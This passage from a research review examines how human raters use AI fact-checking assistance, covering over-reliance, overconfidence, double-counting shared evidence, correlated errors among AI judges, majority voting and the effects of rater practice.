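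Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found no gain in accuracy from withholding the AI's recommendation. Their 290 participants judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no help, some saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the AI's evidence and uncertainty without seeing a recommendation. All three groups were about equally accurate.

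The groups differed in the kind of error they made. Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two cases apart from how much evidence they need before saying yes. Recommendations made people more willing to say that the theme was present, while people who explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from those without help. A similar shift among fact-checkers could mean that they approve more false sentences and reject fewer true ones, with no change in overall accuracy. But the people who explored the evidence also moved in that direction, by about half as much as those given a simple recommendation, so the contrast is less clear than the significance tests suggest.

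Recommendations seemed to be what helped clinicians in one medical experiment. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), 35 clinicians heard descriptions of injured patients and decided, under time pressure, whether each needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A display summarising the patient's condition did not significantly improve their decisions. Adding recommendations to the display did, raising the odds of a correct decision to 1.8 times the odds with no display, even though a quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

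This is only weak evidence against verdict-free help, because the two displays did not differ significantly. The summary also added little new information, because it organised what the clinicians were hearing anyway, whereas a quote from a web page can tell a rater something they didn't know. And the recommendation appeared only after the description had ended, when the clinicians had often already chosen a first answer.

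Another fact-checking experiment found that explanations need not increase over-reliance when people can easily consult the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) showed 208 people an AI's verdict on each of eight claims, along with two documents they could open on the same screen. Some also read a written explanation. People used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, and the explanations made no significant difference to either rate.

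That seems to conflict with what happened when Jain and colleagues added reasoning and verdicts to their quotes. But Warren and colleagues showed every participant a verdict, so their experiment can't show what happens without one. Their participants also faced a different choice from fact-checking raters, who have to settle the question themselves. Participants decided whether to use the AI's verdict or "do more research", and someone in doubt could choose research without having to do any.

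People read less when they had a written explanation. Of those without one, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. If people treat an explanation as a substitute for the evidence, showing them both won't give them the full benefit of either.

### When would a verdict be worth showing?

Three of these experiments measured evidence against a verdict with an explanation, and each found the same trade. The verdict did better where the AI was right, and the evidence did better by a wider margin where it was wrong. From the two margins, one can calculate how accurate the AI would have to be for the forms to tie:

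| | Verdict's lead where the AI was right | Evidence's lead where the AI was wrong | AI accuracy at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 7 points | 19 points | 74% |
| Si and colleagues | 8 points | 19 points | 70% |
| Irons and colleagues | 14 points | 40 points | 74% |

The three probably agree so closely partly by luck, since the groups were small and the tasks differed. Still, all three suggest that an AI has to be right on about three quarters of the items before its verdicts help raters more than its evidence does. The AI's accuracy on the low-confidence sentences is well below that.

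Speed is the main argument for showing a verdict anyway. Reading paragraphs took people two and a half times as long as reading ChatGPT's explanation, and in Benk and Miller's experiment the group without recommendations was the slowest. In the fact-checking study, every form of help slowed raters down, and quotes slowed them more than some other forms did. A developer with a fixed budget could spend the time saved by showing a verdict on more ratings per sentence, although extra ratings won't correct an error that most raters make because they have all read the same wrong verdict.

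An AI accurate enough to make its verdicts worth showing may also be accurate enough to work without the rater. If the scores for the two kinds of sentence stayed the same as the AI's overall accuracy changed, raters shown quotes would do better than raters shown reasoning and verdicts until the AI was right about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, the AI alone would beat both groups, so showing the verdict would be the most accurate choice only between those two figures. Majority voting would widen this range by making the assisted raters more accurate, and raters would also do better on easier sentences, so the exact limits mean little. But if a developer routes items by confidence, raters will rarely see the items on which a verdict would help them most.

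## Why do raters ignore good advice and follow bad advice?

A rater who rejects good advice may doubt the assistant or may be too sure of their own answer. Either way, the rater keeps a wrong answer despite seeing a better one, so the rejection alone doesn't show which is the cause. The cause matters because telling raters how accurate the assistant is could help those who doubt it, but would do little for those who are overconfident.

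### Doubt or overconfidence?

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tried to separate the two causes in a fact-checking experiment. In 2024, they recruited people through Prolific to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia pages were true. Participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each right answer and a chance of a $20 prize that rose with their accuracy. The AI gave them only a probability, such as a 70% chance that the statement was true, without a verdict or argument. GPT-4o produced these probabilities without web access, and the researchers adjusted them to be well calibrated.

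In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true. They were right 73.5% of the time, and GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. But people and GPT-4o did well on different statements. When GPT-4o gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they used knowledge or evidence that its estimate didn't reflect. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, people would have been right more often if they had followed it.

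This shows that people underused confident advice, but not why. To find out, Agarwal and colleagues ran a second stage in which about 2,000 other people judged some statements with the AI's probability and some without it. The researchers used the unaided judgements to estimate how good people's own evidence was. They then compared how strongly people responded to that evidence, and to the AI, with how strongly they should have.

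People gave the AI nearly as much weight as they should have, but gave their own evidence far too much. Correcting only their overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting only their slight underweighting of the AI would have raised it by 0.1 points. Their stated probabilities were also overconfident. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true, and this miscalibration was worst among people who hadn't looked anything up.

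In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a partly overlapping team (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the reverse among professionals. They had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities. The radiologists gave their own judgement roughly the right weight and the AI far too little.

A simple model makes the two groups comparable. It uses odds, so that a 75% chance is odds of 3 to 1:

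*final odds = (AI's odds)<sup>b</sup> × (own odds)<sup>c</sup>*

If both answers are equally likely beforehand and the two sources are independent, *b* and *c* should both be 1. The table shows the fact-checking paper's weights for each group. The last two columns are calculated from those weights for someone whose own evidence justifies 75% confidence in an answer that the AI disputes.

| | Weight on AI (*b*) | Weight on own judgement (*c*) | How sure they feel before seeing the AI | How sure the AI must be to change their mind |
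|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 1 | 75% | 75% |
| Fact-checking participants | 0.8 | 1.6 | 85% | 90% |
| Radiologists | 0.26 | 0.87 | 72% | 98% |

If the AI were 85% sure, members of both groups would wrongly overrule it. The fact-checkers would do so because they felt too sure, and the radiologists because they discounted what they saw.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. This is only a hypothesis, because the two experiments also used different tasks and AI systems. The radiology paper leaves open whether radiologists reasoned badly or misjudged how good the AI was. Agarwal and colleagues had not pre-registered the fact-checking analysis. It also assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way, so it could be averaging over some people who ignored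 the AI and others who copied it.

Raters in the study by Jain and colleagues also came from Prolific and checked facts, so overconfidence is the more likely problem there. The raters scored their confidence in every answer on a four-point scale. The researchers could have used those scores to test for overconfidence, but left them out of their analysis.

Overconfidence does more harm as the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how accurate the same people would be with probabilities from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading mid-2026 model with web search. Sol alone was right on 86.4% of a sample of the statements. If people responded to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's, they would be right on 83.0%, which is 3.4 points lower. By the same calculation, people using GPT-4o do 0.8 points better than GPT-4o alone. The projection for Sol may be too pessimistic, since people might defer more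 to a model they knew to be better.

Still, misused evidence probably did not cause most of the errors. Agarwal and colleagues attribute at least 7.7% of assisted participants' wrong answers to it. The true share could be higher, but many of the other errors probably came from too little evidence, which better-judged confidence would not fix.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Giving advice too little weight can't explain why it sometimes makes people worse, because someone who moves only slightly towards sound information should still gain slightly. The radiologists did not improve on average when they saw the AI's probabilities, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. The probabilities helped when the AI was highly confident and hurt when it was uncertain. The radiologists' diagnoses did improve when they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used.

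In the model that best fitted the results, radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

An invented case shows how this can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A shadow on an X-ray suggests disease, with odds of 3 to 1. The patient's history suggests the opposite, with odds of 5 to 1 against. Together they give odds of 3 to 5, or a 37.5% chance of disease, so the radiologist correctly favours "healthy". The AI, which has seen only the X-ray, then reports a 75% chance of disease. Its report is based on the same shadow, so it adds no new evidence. But a radiologist who treats it as new evidence multiplies the odds by 3 again, gets 9 to 5, and changes the diagnosis to "diseased" with 64% confidence.

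Distrust offers some protection here. With the radiologists' actual weight of 0.26 on the AI, the chance of disease would rise only to about 44%, and the diagnosis would not change. Errors in such cases could become more common if radiologists were persuaded to trust the AI more without being taught to notice shared evidence.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call the mistake correlation neglect in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*. Their mathematical model describes how the overlap between what a person knows and what an AI knows affects whether the AI's advice helps or hurts the person.

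In the experiment with Wikipedia statements, unaided people's assessments correlated only weakly with the AI's (0.13 on true statements and 0.20 on false ones), probably because people could search the web while GPT-4o worked from memory. The assistant that Jain and colleagues built searches the same web as the raters, so raters are more at risk of counting the same evidence twice. For example, a rater might read a misleading quote, begin to believe the sentence, and then take the assistant's verdict of "Accurate" as confirmation, even though the verdict rests on the same quote.

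This could help explain why a verdict with evidence and reasoning misled raters more than a verdict alone. On sentences the assistant got wrong, the regression coefficient was −0.77 for the verdict with evidence and reasoning, and no worse than −0.34 for the verdict alone. But a reasoned argument may also be more persuasive than a bare verdict, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Either would be a reason to show raters the quotes without the verdict.

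### Is checking worth the effort?

Following advice without checking it can be a sensible bet. Jain and colleagues cite work by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) that treats over-reliance as a trade-off between the cost of checking and its benefit. On this account, a person should check only if

*chance the AI is wrong × chance that checking reveals it × reward > cost of checking*

The fact-checking participants earned 35 cents for each right answer. If checking takes 45 seconds and catches half of the AI's errors, then checking an AI that is right 90% of the time gains 0.1 × 0.5 × 35 = 1.75 cents, or $1.40 an hour. Checking an AI that is right 60% of the time gains 7 cents, or $5.60 an hour. Few people would bother to check for $1.40 an hour, and their occasional mistakes would not mean that they had misunderstood the AI.

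Participants' behaviour partly fits this account. Agarwal and colleagues found that people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when it rated it 50% likely. They also cut back where it did little harm. On statements that the AI rated more than 75% likely to be true, seeing the probability made people about seven seconds faster and less likely to consult outside sources, but the accuracy they would have reached on their own evidence alone fell by only 0.3 percentage points. It fell by 2.7 points on statements rated less than 25% likely to be true, but there were few of these, and the loss across all statements was 0.1 points.

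The account doesn't explain why people then overruled the AI. Someone who wants to save effort would skip the search and copy a confident answer. Participants searched less when the AI was confident, but they still did worse than if they had copied its answers. A developer who sees raters rushing therefore can't conclude that they are following the assistant.

### Can a better assistant make people less accurate?

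If people try less when advice is good, a more accurate assistant could produce a less accurate team. Dell'Acqua models this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with a recruiter who must decide whether a candidate is good. The recruiter can accept the AI's recommendation without effort, or spend effort *C* to find out for certain. The effort is worthwhile only if accepting the recommendation would leave a chance of error above *C*.

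Suppose that a right decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, that the effort of checking, *C*, is 0.2, and that every recommendation is equally reliable. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, accepting is worth 0.75 and checking is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the recruiter checks everything and is always right. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, accepting is worth 0.85, so the recruiter stops checking and the team's accuracy falls from 100% to 85%. The recruiter is still better off with the better AI (0.85 against 0.8), but the employer, who doesn't bear the effort of checking, is worse off.

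In the model, effort always leads to the right answer, which makes the effect as large as possible. Dell'Acqua notes that if effort only improves the odds of a right answer, the benefit of a very good AI can still outweigh the loss of attention.

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick out the candidates who were good at mathematics. The applications came from an international survey that had measured people's mathematical skill. Each recruiter had no AI, a perfect AI, an AI they were told was right about 85% of the time, or an AI they were told was right about 75% of the time. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent longer on each application, followed its recommendation less automatically, and made more accurate assessments than those with the 85% AI. This effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

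In *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), Collins argues that the recruiter study's title gets the problem backwards. Collins calculates from the regression results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the 75%-accurate AI and 74.4% with the 85%-accurate AI. These figures depend on an assumption about the type of regression, but if they are roughly right, recruiters with the better AI would have gained more than ten percentage points by following every recommendation. They may have been less attentive, but they lost accuracy by overruling the AI too often, which is under-reliance.

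The one-point difference between the two groups is also fragile. Collins notes that the measure that showed a significant difference took account of recruiters' confidence, and that the result only just passed the usual threshold for significance. The descriptions also differed in more than the percentage. Recruiters read that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some", so it is impossible to tell which words, if any, caused the difference. Collins is more confident in the findings on time and effort.

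The experiment suggests that a weak assistant might at least keep raters alert when they check facts, but there is little sign of this in the study by Jain and colleagues. Raters in that study followed many of the assistant's wrong verdicts when it gave reasons, despite the warnings and the extra time they spent on each sentence.

### Paying raters to be accurate

If raters follow wrong verdicts because checking isn't worth the effort, a larger reward should make them check more. Jain and colleagues report that earlier research, including work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, found that higher pay for performance reduced over-reliance. To test this, they repeated three of their own experiments with a bonus: one without assistance, one with search results and quotes, and one with reasoning and verdicts as well. Raters who completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right received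 a bonus equal to their hourly pay.

The bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the harder sentences, those the assistant would have got wrong (p = 0.049). So without the bonus, they had not been trying as hard as they could. Over all 280 low-confidence sentences, their gain was small enough to be due to chance.

The bonus did not help raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts. On the sentences the assistant got wrong, they again did significantly worse than unaided raters who could earn the same bonus. The gap was more than 20 percentage points (regression coefficient −1.11), compared with about 16 in the original experiment (−0.77). It probably widened because the bonus helped only the unaided raters.

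The bonus seems to have slowed raters down by about the same amount whatever they were shown, so lack of effort does not easily explain why assisted raters were misled. They may have spent the extra time rereading the assistant's argument, whereas unaided raters would have had to search for their own evidence. This is a guess, because Jain and colleagues did not record how raters used the time.

The experiment doesn't refute the cost account, though. The bonus was all or nothing, so a rater who expected to finish well above or well below 80% had little reason to take more care over any one sentence. The assisted groups with a bonus also worked a week later than the unaided group, and the gain for unaided raters is barely significant. Raters were also paid by the hour and told to put quality before quantity, so they had less reason to rush than people paid by the item, for whom a bonus might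 do more.

### What the remedies give up

The simplest remedy for uncritical copying is to make raters decide before they see the advice. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing measure, because it forces people to think the problem through. Jain and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that it can reduce over-reliance. This fits well with the explanation that raters copy to save effort, since a rater who has already done the work saves no effort by copying.

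Asking raters to commit to an answer before they see the AI's could make matters worse if they are overconfident. They will overrate the answer they have just worked out, and to take good advice they must now abandon it publicly, or at least on the record. The evidence on this is thin, though Guo and colleagues found that people who predicted re-arrests before seeing the AI's answer were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

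Giving raters more time is a gentler measure, but it seems to help only if they have something useful to do with that time. In the bonus experiment, raters slowed down and still followed the wrong verdicts. Raters also spent a long time on bare search results without clearly benefiting.

Another approach is to make the assistant sound less sure. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues as a sign that expressing uncertainty in words, such as "I'm not sure, but", may work better than giving a number. In their own study, which used a word and a percentage together, adding the assistant's confidence to its reasoning and verdicts seems to have slightly reduced reliance whether the assistant was right or wrong. The harm from wrong advice shrank a little (a coefficient of −0.64 instead of −0.77), while accuracy when the assistant was right fell from 86% to 84%. Both changes could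 be due to chance, but together they look like less over-reliance but more under-reliance.

Routing makes that drawback hard to avoid. Every sentence in the low-confidence set has a confidence between 0.50 and 0.62, so an accurate confidence label would be nearly the same on all of them. Raters could learn from it to be wary in general, but not which verdicts to reject.

Jain and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues and Si and colleagues for the finding that contrasting explanations, which argue for both sides, reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. They cite He and colleagues (2025) for a similar risk when people work through a decision with the AI in several visible steps.

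The most direct remedy for overconfidence is to prompt raters to examine their own confidence. According to Jain and colleagues, studies by Ma and colleagues in 2023 and 2024 suggest that this can help. In principle, it can lead raters to accept more good advice without accepting more bad advice, because a rater who knows which of their answers are uncertain can defer to the assistant on only those. A prompt that just made raters doubt all their answers would lead them to accept more bad advice along with the good.

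In the fact-checking experiment, removing overconfidence completely would have added 1.7 points when people judged every statement. But Agarwal and colleagues found almost nothing to gain on the statements that their best policy sends to people, where the AI's probability was between 33% and 69%. The AI was nearly undecided on these statements, so there was little good advice for people to ignore. Their answers were already about as accurate as the best statistical combination of their judgements and the AI's.

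Showing people the AI's probability also helps little when the AI is unsure. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability on the rest raised overall accuracy by only 0.2 points, which was not significant. The radiology study similarly concluded that nearly all cases should go either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it. However, both experiments gave people only probabilities. A web page that a rater had not found can still be informative when the AI's probability is near 50%, which may be why quotes helped the raters in the study by Jain and colleagues.

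A designer could also offset people's overconfidence by exaggerating the AI's confidence. With the weights in the table, an AI that was 75% sure would have to claim 90% to make a fact-checker with equally good evidence on the other side undecided, as they should be. Agarwal and colleagues considered such policies but did not test them on participants. They warn that the benefit may wear off as people learn that the AI's stated probabilities are not calibrated.

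## Are several weak assistants better than one?

One AI's verdict helps little on the sentences that routing sends to people, because the AI is nearly undecided about them. Several AIs might help more, because if each is right somewhat more often than wrong and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right more often than any one of them. But AI models share many of their mistakes, and the few relevant experiments suggest that people don't account for this when they read several opinions.

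### What independent votes are worth

Suppose that, on questions with two possible answers, each assistant is right 60% of the time, a rater is right 70% of the time, and all their errors are independent.

| Number of assistants | Majority of the assistants | Rater who weighs all the votes correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% |
| 3 | 65% | 72% |
| 5 | 68% | 74% |
| 11 | 75% | 79% |
| 25 | 85% | 87% |

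One such assistant adds nothing, but three already help a little, although their majority is still less accurate than the rater.

To weigh the votes correctly, the rater can give each opinion a weight equal to the natural logarithm of its odds of being right (its log-odds). The rater's own answer has a weight of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, and each assistant's has a weight of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If the opinions are independent, their weights add up. Two assistants who both disagree with the rater have a combined weight of 0.81, slightly less than the rater's. Three have 1.22, which outweighs the rater's answer and leaves it with a 41% chance of being right.

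An assistant that agrees with the rater cancels out one that disagrees, so only the margin between the two sides matters. With five assistants, the rater should defer if at least four disagree, but not if only three do.

### When the assistants share a source

Now suppose the assistants check sentences by searching the web. On 40% of sentences they all find the same page and give the same verdict, which is right 60% of the time. On the other sentences they read different pages and their errors are independent. Each assistant is still right 60% of the time overall, but the correlation between any two assistants' errors is 0.4.

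A majority vote of five assistants is now right 65% of the time instead of 68%, and a majority vote of 25 is right 75% of the time instead of 85%. No number of assistants could get above 84%, because on 40% of sentences the panel is no more accurate than a single assistant.

The bigger change is in what a unanimous vote means:

| Vote of five assistants | Chance the majority is right, independent errors | Chance the majority is right, shared page on 40% of sentences |
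|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 60% | 60% |
| 4–1 | 77% | 77% |
| 5–0 | 88% | 63% |

Five independent assistants would agree unanimously on only 9% of sentences. These five agree unanimously on 45%, mostly because they have read the same page. A 4–1 split can only happen when they have read different pages, so it is as informative as it would be from independent assistants. The rater, who is right 70% of the time, should therefore defer to an opposing 4–1 majority but not to a unanimous one.

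A rater who overlooked this would become less accurate by taking the assistants' advice. If the three assistants were independent, deferring to them whenever they all disagreed with the rater would raise the rater's accuracy to 72%. With the shared page, the same rule would lower the rater's accuracy to 67%.

Real assistants fall somewhere between copies of one another and independent judges, and a unanimous panel of them is usually more reliable than a split one. How much more reliable depends on why the assistants agree, which the rater can't tell from the votes.

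### How alike are real models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On a set with four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a harder set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more of their wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

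This measure doesn't work for fact-checks with only two verdicts, because two models that are both wrong about a sentence have to give the same verdict. For these, the important measure is how often the models are wrong about the same sentences, after allowing for chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of sentences by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they match on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, they score 0.5.

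In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of score to questions with more than two answers and to models that report probabilities. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. They warn that AI systems checking one another could therefore fail together at a time when people increasingly depend on them.

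The same trend is mildly encouraging for weak assistants, since less accurate models made less similar mistakes. But the assistant in the fact-checking study was weak only on the low-confidence sentences, so a panel of assistants like it could still share many errors.

More recent studies have measured the overlap within panels of AI judges. They often convert it into an "effective" number of votes:

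*effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. With no correlation, nine judges count as nine. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth only 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above 1/*ρ*, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes this as a ceiling on how much independent evidence a larger panel can supply.

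The effective number describes how much the share of wrong votes varies from item to item, and it can make a panel look less useful than it is. In the shared-page example, 25 assistants count as only 2.4 effective votes, but their majority is right about as often as a majority of 11 independent assistants. The nine-judge study gives more direct evidence of trouble. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, which would have happened less than once if their errors had been independent. A rater could not tell from the votes that the judges were wrong on those items.

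A vote does not always beat the best single judge. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shopping. Together, the 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still did better than every individual judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. The study attributes this to shared errors, since models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Part of the gap may also come from giving the weakest model's vote the same weight as the best model's.

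The Colombian study also found that at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. Fifteen independent random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 98.7% of the time, so the study's conclusion that the models collectively know the answers is too generous.

### Fifty samples from one model

Jain and colleagues ran their model 50 times on each sentence. All the runs used one model with the same training data and search tool, so they aren't equivalent to a panel of 50 different assistants. For any sentence, the model has some fixed chance of answering "Accurate". Running it more often gives a better estimate of that chance, but doesn't correct whatever biases the model toward the wrong answer. If a misleading page gives the model a 60% chance of reaching the wrong verdict, 50 runs will usually produce a wrong majority, and 5,000 runs almost always will.

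Suppose 33 runs are usable, about the average in the study, and they split 20 to 13. If the runs were independent and each right 60% of the time, a margin of seven would make the majority about 94% likely to be right. But a 20 to 13 split gives a confidence of 0.61, which puts the sentence in the low-confidence set. The majority verdict in that set was right only 60.5% of the time, about as often as a single assistant with 60% accuracy.

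The split is still useful for estimating confidence, and routing depends on it. But counting each run as independent evidence would be a mistake. Some people may do this when a chatbot repeats itself. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), one of several reasons participants gave for becoming more confident in an answer was that ChatGPT had given it more than once.

Changing the prompt makes runs somewhat less alike, but changing the model has a larger effect. In the online-shopping study, judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within the same model family and 0.34 across different families. A developer who wants a second opinion should therefore try a different model before a new prompt.

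### Two fact-checks with opposite verdicts

The debate version of the fact-checking study gave raters two opinions that always disagreed. For each sentence, Jain and colleagues took the best run that concluded "Accurate" and the best that concluded "Inaccurate", as scored by a model trained on fact-checkers' preferences. They showed raters both runs in full, including the search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts.

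On the low-confidence sentences, raters who saw both sides of the debate did slightly worse than unaided raters (64.9% against 67.3%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The debate didn't cause over-reliance where the majority verdict was wrong, but it also didn't help where that verdict was right. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored the debate, which contained twice as much text as the next longest form of help.

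Two opposite verdicts cancel out as votes, so a debate can help only through its evidence and arguments. Quotes shown without a verdict helped raters, so the extra reading or the arguments themselves may have hindered them here. The arguments were probably weaker than they could have been, because Jain and colleagues had not trained the model to argue for both sides.

### Asking for a second opinion

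Second opinions seem to make people more sceptical of an AI without making them better at spotting its mistakes. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked people to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw the answers of an AI that was right on 15 of them, and some also saw a second opinion.

In the first experiment, with 428 people, the second opinions came from other online workers. People who saw them followed the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy did not change significantly. In the second experiment, with 516 people, some participants were told that the second opinions came from another AI, although they were the same workers' judgements. This label did not significantly change how much people relied on the first AI. Accuracy fell significantly in two of the four groups that saw second opinions and didn't improve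 in the other two.

Some of these opinions were very poor. Lu and colleagues chose workers according to how often they agreed with the AI, and one set agreed with it only 30% of the time. If the AI is right 75% of the time, someone who agrees with it that rarely can be right at most 55% of the time, by being right in all of the 30% of cases where they agree and in the 25% where the AI is wrong. Such advice unsurprisingly didn't raise accuracy. It is more worrying for oversight that people so readily abandoned sound advice because of it.

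A third experiment, with 336 people, let participants request a second opinion. Overall, the results were much the same. Among people who made at least one request, those whose second opinions usually agreed with the AI followed fewer of its mistakes without rejecting more of its right answers. This is promising, but people who ask for a second opinion may differ in other ways from those who don't.

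### Following the majority

With more than two advisers, people can also follow the majority. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 260 people in Japan make 50 predictions each with the help of one, three or five AI advisers. They predicted one of three things: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. Participants answered, read each adviser's prediction and reasons, and answered again.

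Three advisers were better than one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, for example, accuracy was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task, although a majority of five equally accurate, independent advisers would be right 84% of the time. The advisers were simple statistical models trained on overlapping data, so they probably shared errors. The experiment can't separate the effect of those errors from the effect of how people used the advice.

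People responded strongly to unanimity. The table gives relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance for panels of three, counting the majority's answer as the advice:

| Task | Switched to right advice: 2–1 panel | Switched to right advice: 3–0 panel | Kept right answer against wrong advice: 2–1 panel | Kept right answer against wrong advice: 3–0 panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 46% | 90% | 60% | 21% |
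| Reoffending | 31% | 54% | 75% | 42% |
| Dating | 37% | 59% | 65% | 32% |

On the income task, people abandoned a correct answer about four times in five when all three advisers were wrong. On the other two tasks, they switched to wrong unanimous advice at least as often as to correct unanimous advice. Scores varied widely between people, so small differences mean little, but there is no sign that people could tell when unanimous advice was wrong.

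A single dissenter weakened the effect. On the reoffending task, people switched to a five-adviser panel's answer 67% of the time when it was unanimous and 38% of the time when one adviser disagreed. When the panel split 3–2, its advice did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion, but another possible explanation is that a 3–2 vote is mathematically worth no more than a single adviser's answer.

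Unanimous advice was usually right in this experiment, so following it often helped. But people also rely more on advice when the agreement behind it is uninformative. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* split an AI's advice into parts based on different kinds of input. People relied on the advice more when the parts agreed, even though agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was correct. The paper cites earlier evidence that people can count dependent sources as separate confirmation even after being told not to.

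Some people also follow a majority to avoid standing alone. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), 94 people discussed social issues with one, three or five AI agents, and felt more pressure to go along with the majority when there were several. The issues had no right answers, so the study can't show whether this pressure makes raters less accurate. In a test with 88 additional participants, Tsuchiya and Baba gave some panels human faces, names and a conversational tone, and found no significant effect on accuracy or reliance.

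### Who should count the votes?

Hardly anyone has tested raters with several weak assistants. Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers were stronger than the participants, since each adviser was right 70% of the time and participants were right 64% of the time before seeing any advice. Lu and colleagues added one opinion to a fairly accurate AI. In the fact-checking study's debate, the assistant was weaker than the raters on the sentences in question, but both opinions came from the same model.

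Until there is better evidence, a developer with several assistants has good reason to count their votes before involving a rater. Tsuchiya and Baba cite earlier research in which people who chose among several opinions seldom beat a simple average. The developer could run the panel on items with golden labels and record how often the majority was right after a 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2 vote. Those figures would already include the effect of shared errors, so nobody would need to estimate a correlation, as long as new items resembled the ones tested. In the shared-page example, the developer would find that unanimous verdicts were right only 63% of the time and could send those sentences to people instead of accepting the verdicts.

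## Do the gains hold for practised raters and for other tasks?

In the fact-checking study, the raters who gained from quotes were lay people with little practice, all doing the same kind of task. Jain and colleagues later ran a third wave of ratings with more practised raters, who still did better in combination with the AI but no longer gained measurably from assistance. Xu and colleagues tried routing and two forms of assistance on other tasks, using questions from nine datasets, and neither routing nor assistance added much.

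### A third wave with practised raters

The third wave used the same Prolific pool. By then, many of its members had checked facts in earlier rounds or for other research teams. About 470 people took part in each of four experiments, which covered all 1,918 sentences. In one experiment, raters worked unaided. In another, they saw the assistant's search results and quotes. A third added the assistant's reasoning and verdicts, and the fourth also added its confidence.

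Individual unaided raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave, and on 74.1% of the low-confidence set, up from 67.3% in the second wave. The table compares unaided raters with those who saw quotes and those who saw everything. The figures marked "about" follow from the hybrids' overall accuracy.

| What raters saw | Individual raters, low-confidence set | Majority vote, low-confidence set | Hybrid, all sentences |
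|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 74.1% | about 78% | 90.3% |
| Search results and quotes | about 76% | about 80% | 90.5% |
| Everything | 70.0% | about 69% | 88.9% |

Hybridisation with unaided raters now gave about 50 more correct verdicts than the AI alone, a gain of 2.6 percentage points, compared with about 30 more in the first wave. It also needed fewer ratings per sentence, 3.6 instead of 5.5.

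Quotes no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw them scored about 76%, hardly better than the 73.3% in the second wave and 75.1% in the follow-up, while unaided raters had nearly caught up. Perhaps quotes mainly lead new raters to a page that settles the question, and practised raters can find one themselves. But quotes may still have helped, because judging by the standard error that Jain and colleagues report for raters who saw everything, the true effect of quotes could be anything from a loss of two or three points to a gain of five or six.

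Showing practised raters the assistant's quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them do significantly worse than unaided raters (p = 0.004). They scored about the same as second-wave raters who saw all of these except the confidence (69.8%). Those second-wave raters had slightly outscored the unaided raters in their wave, but unaided raters had since become much better.

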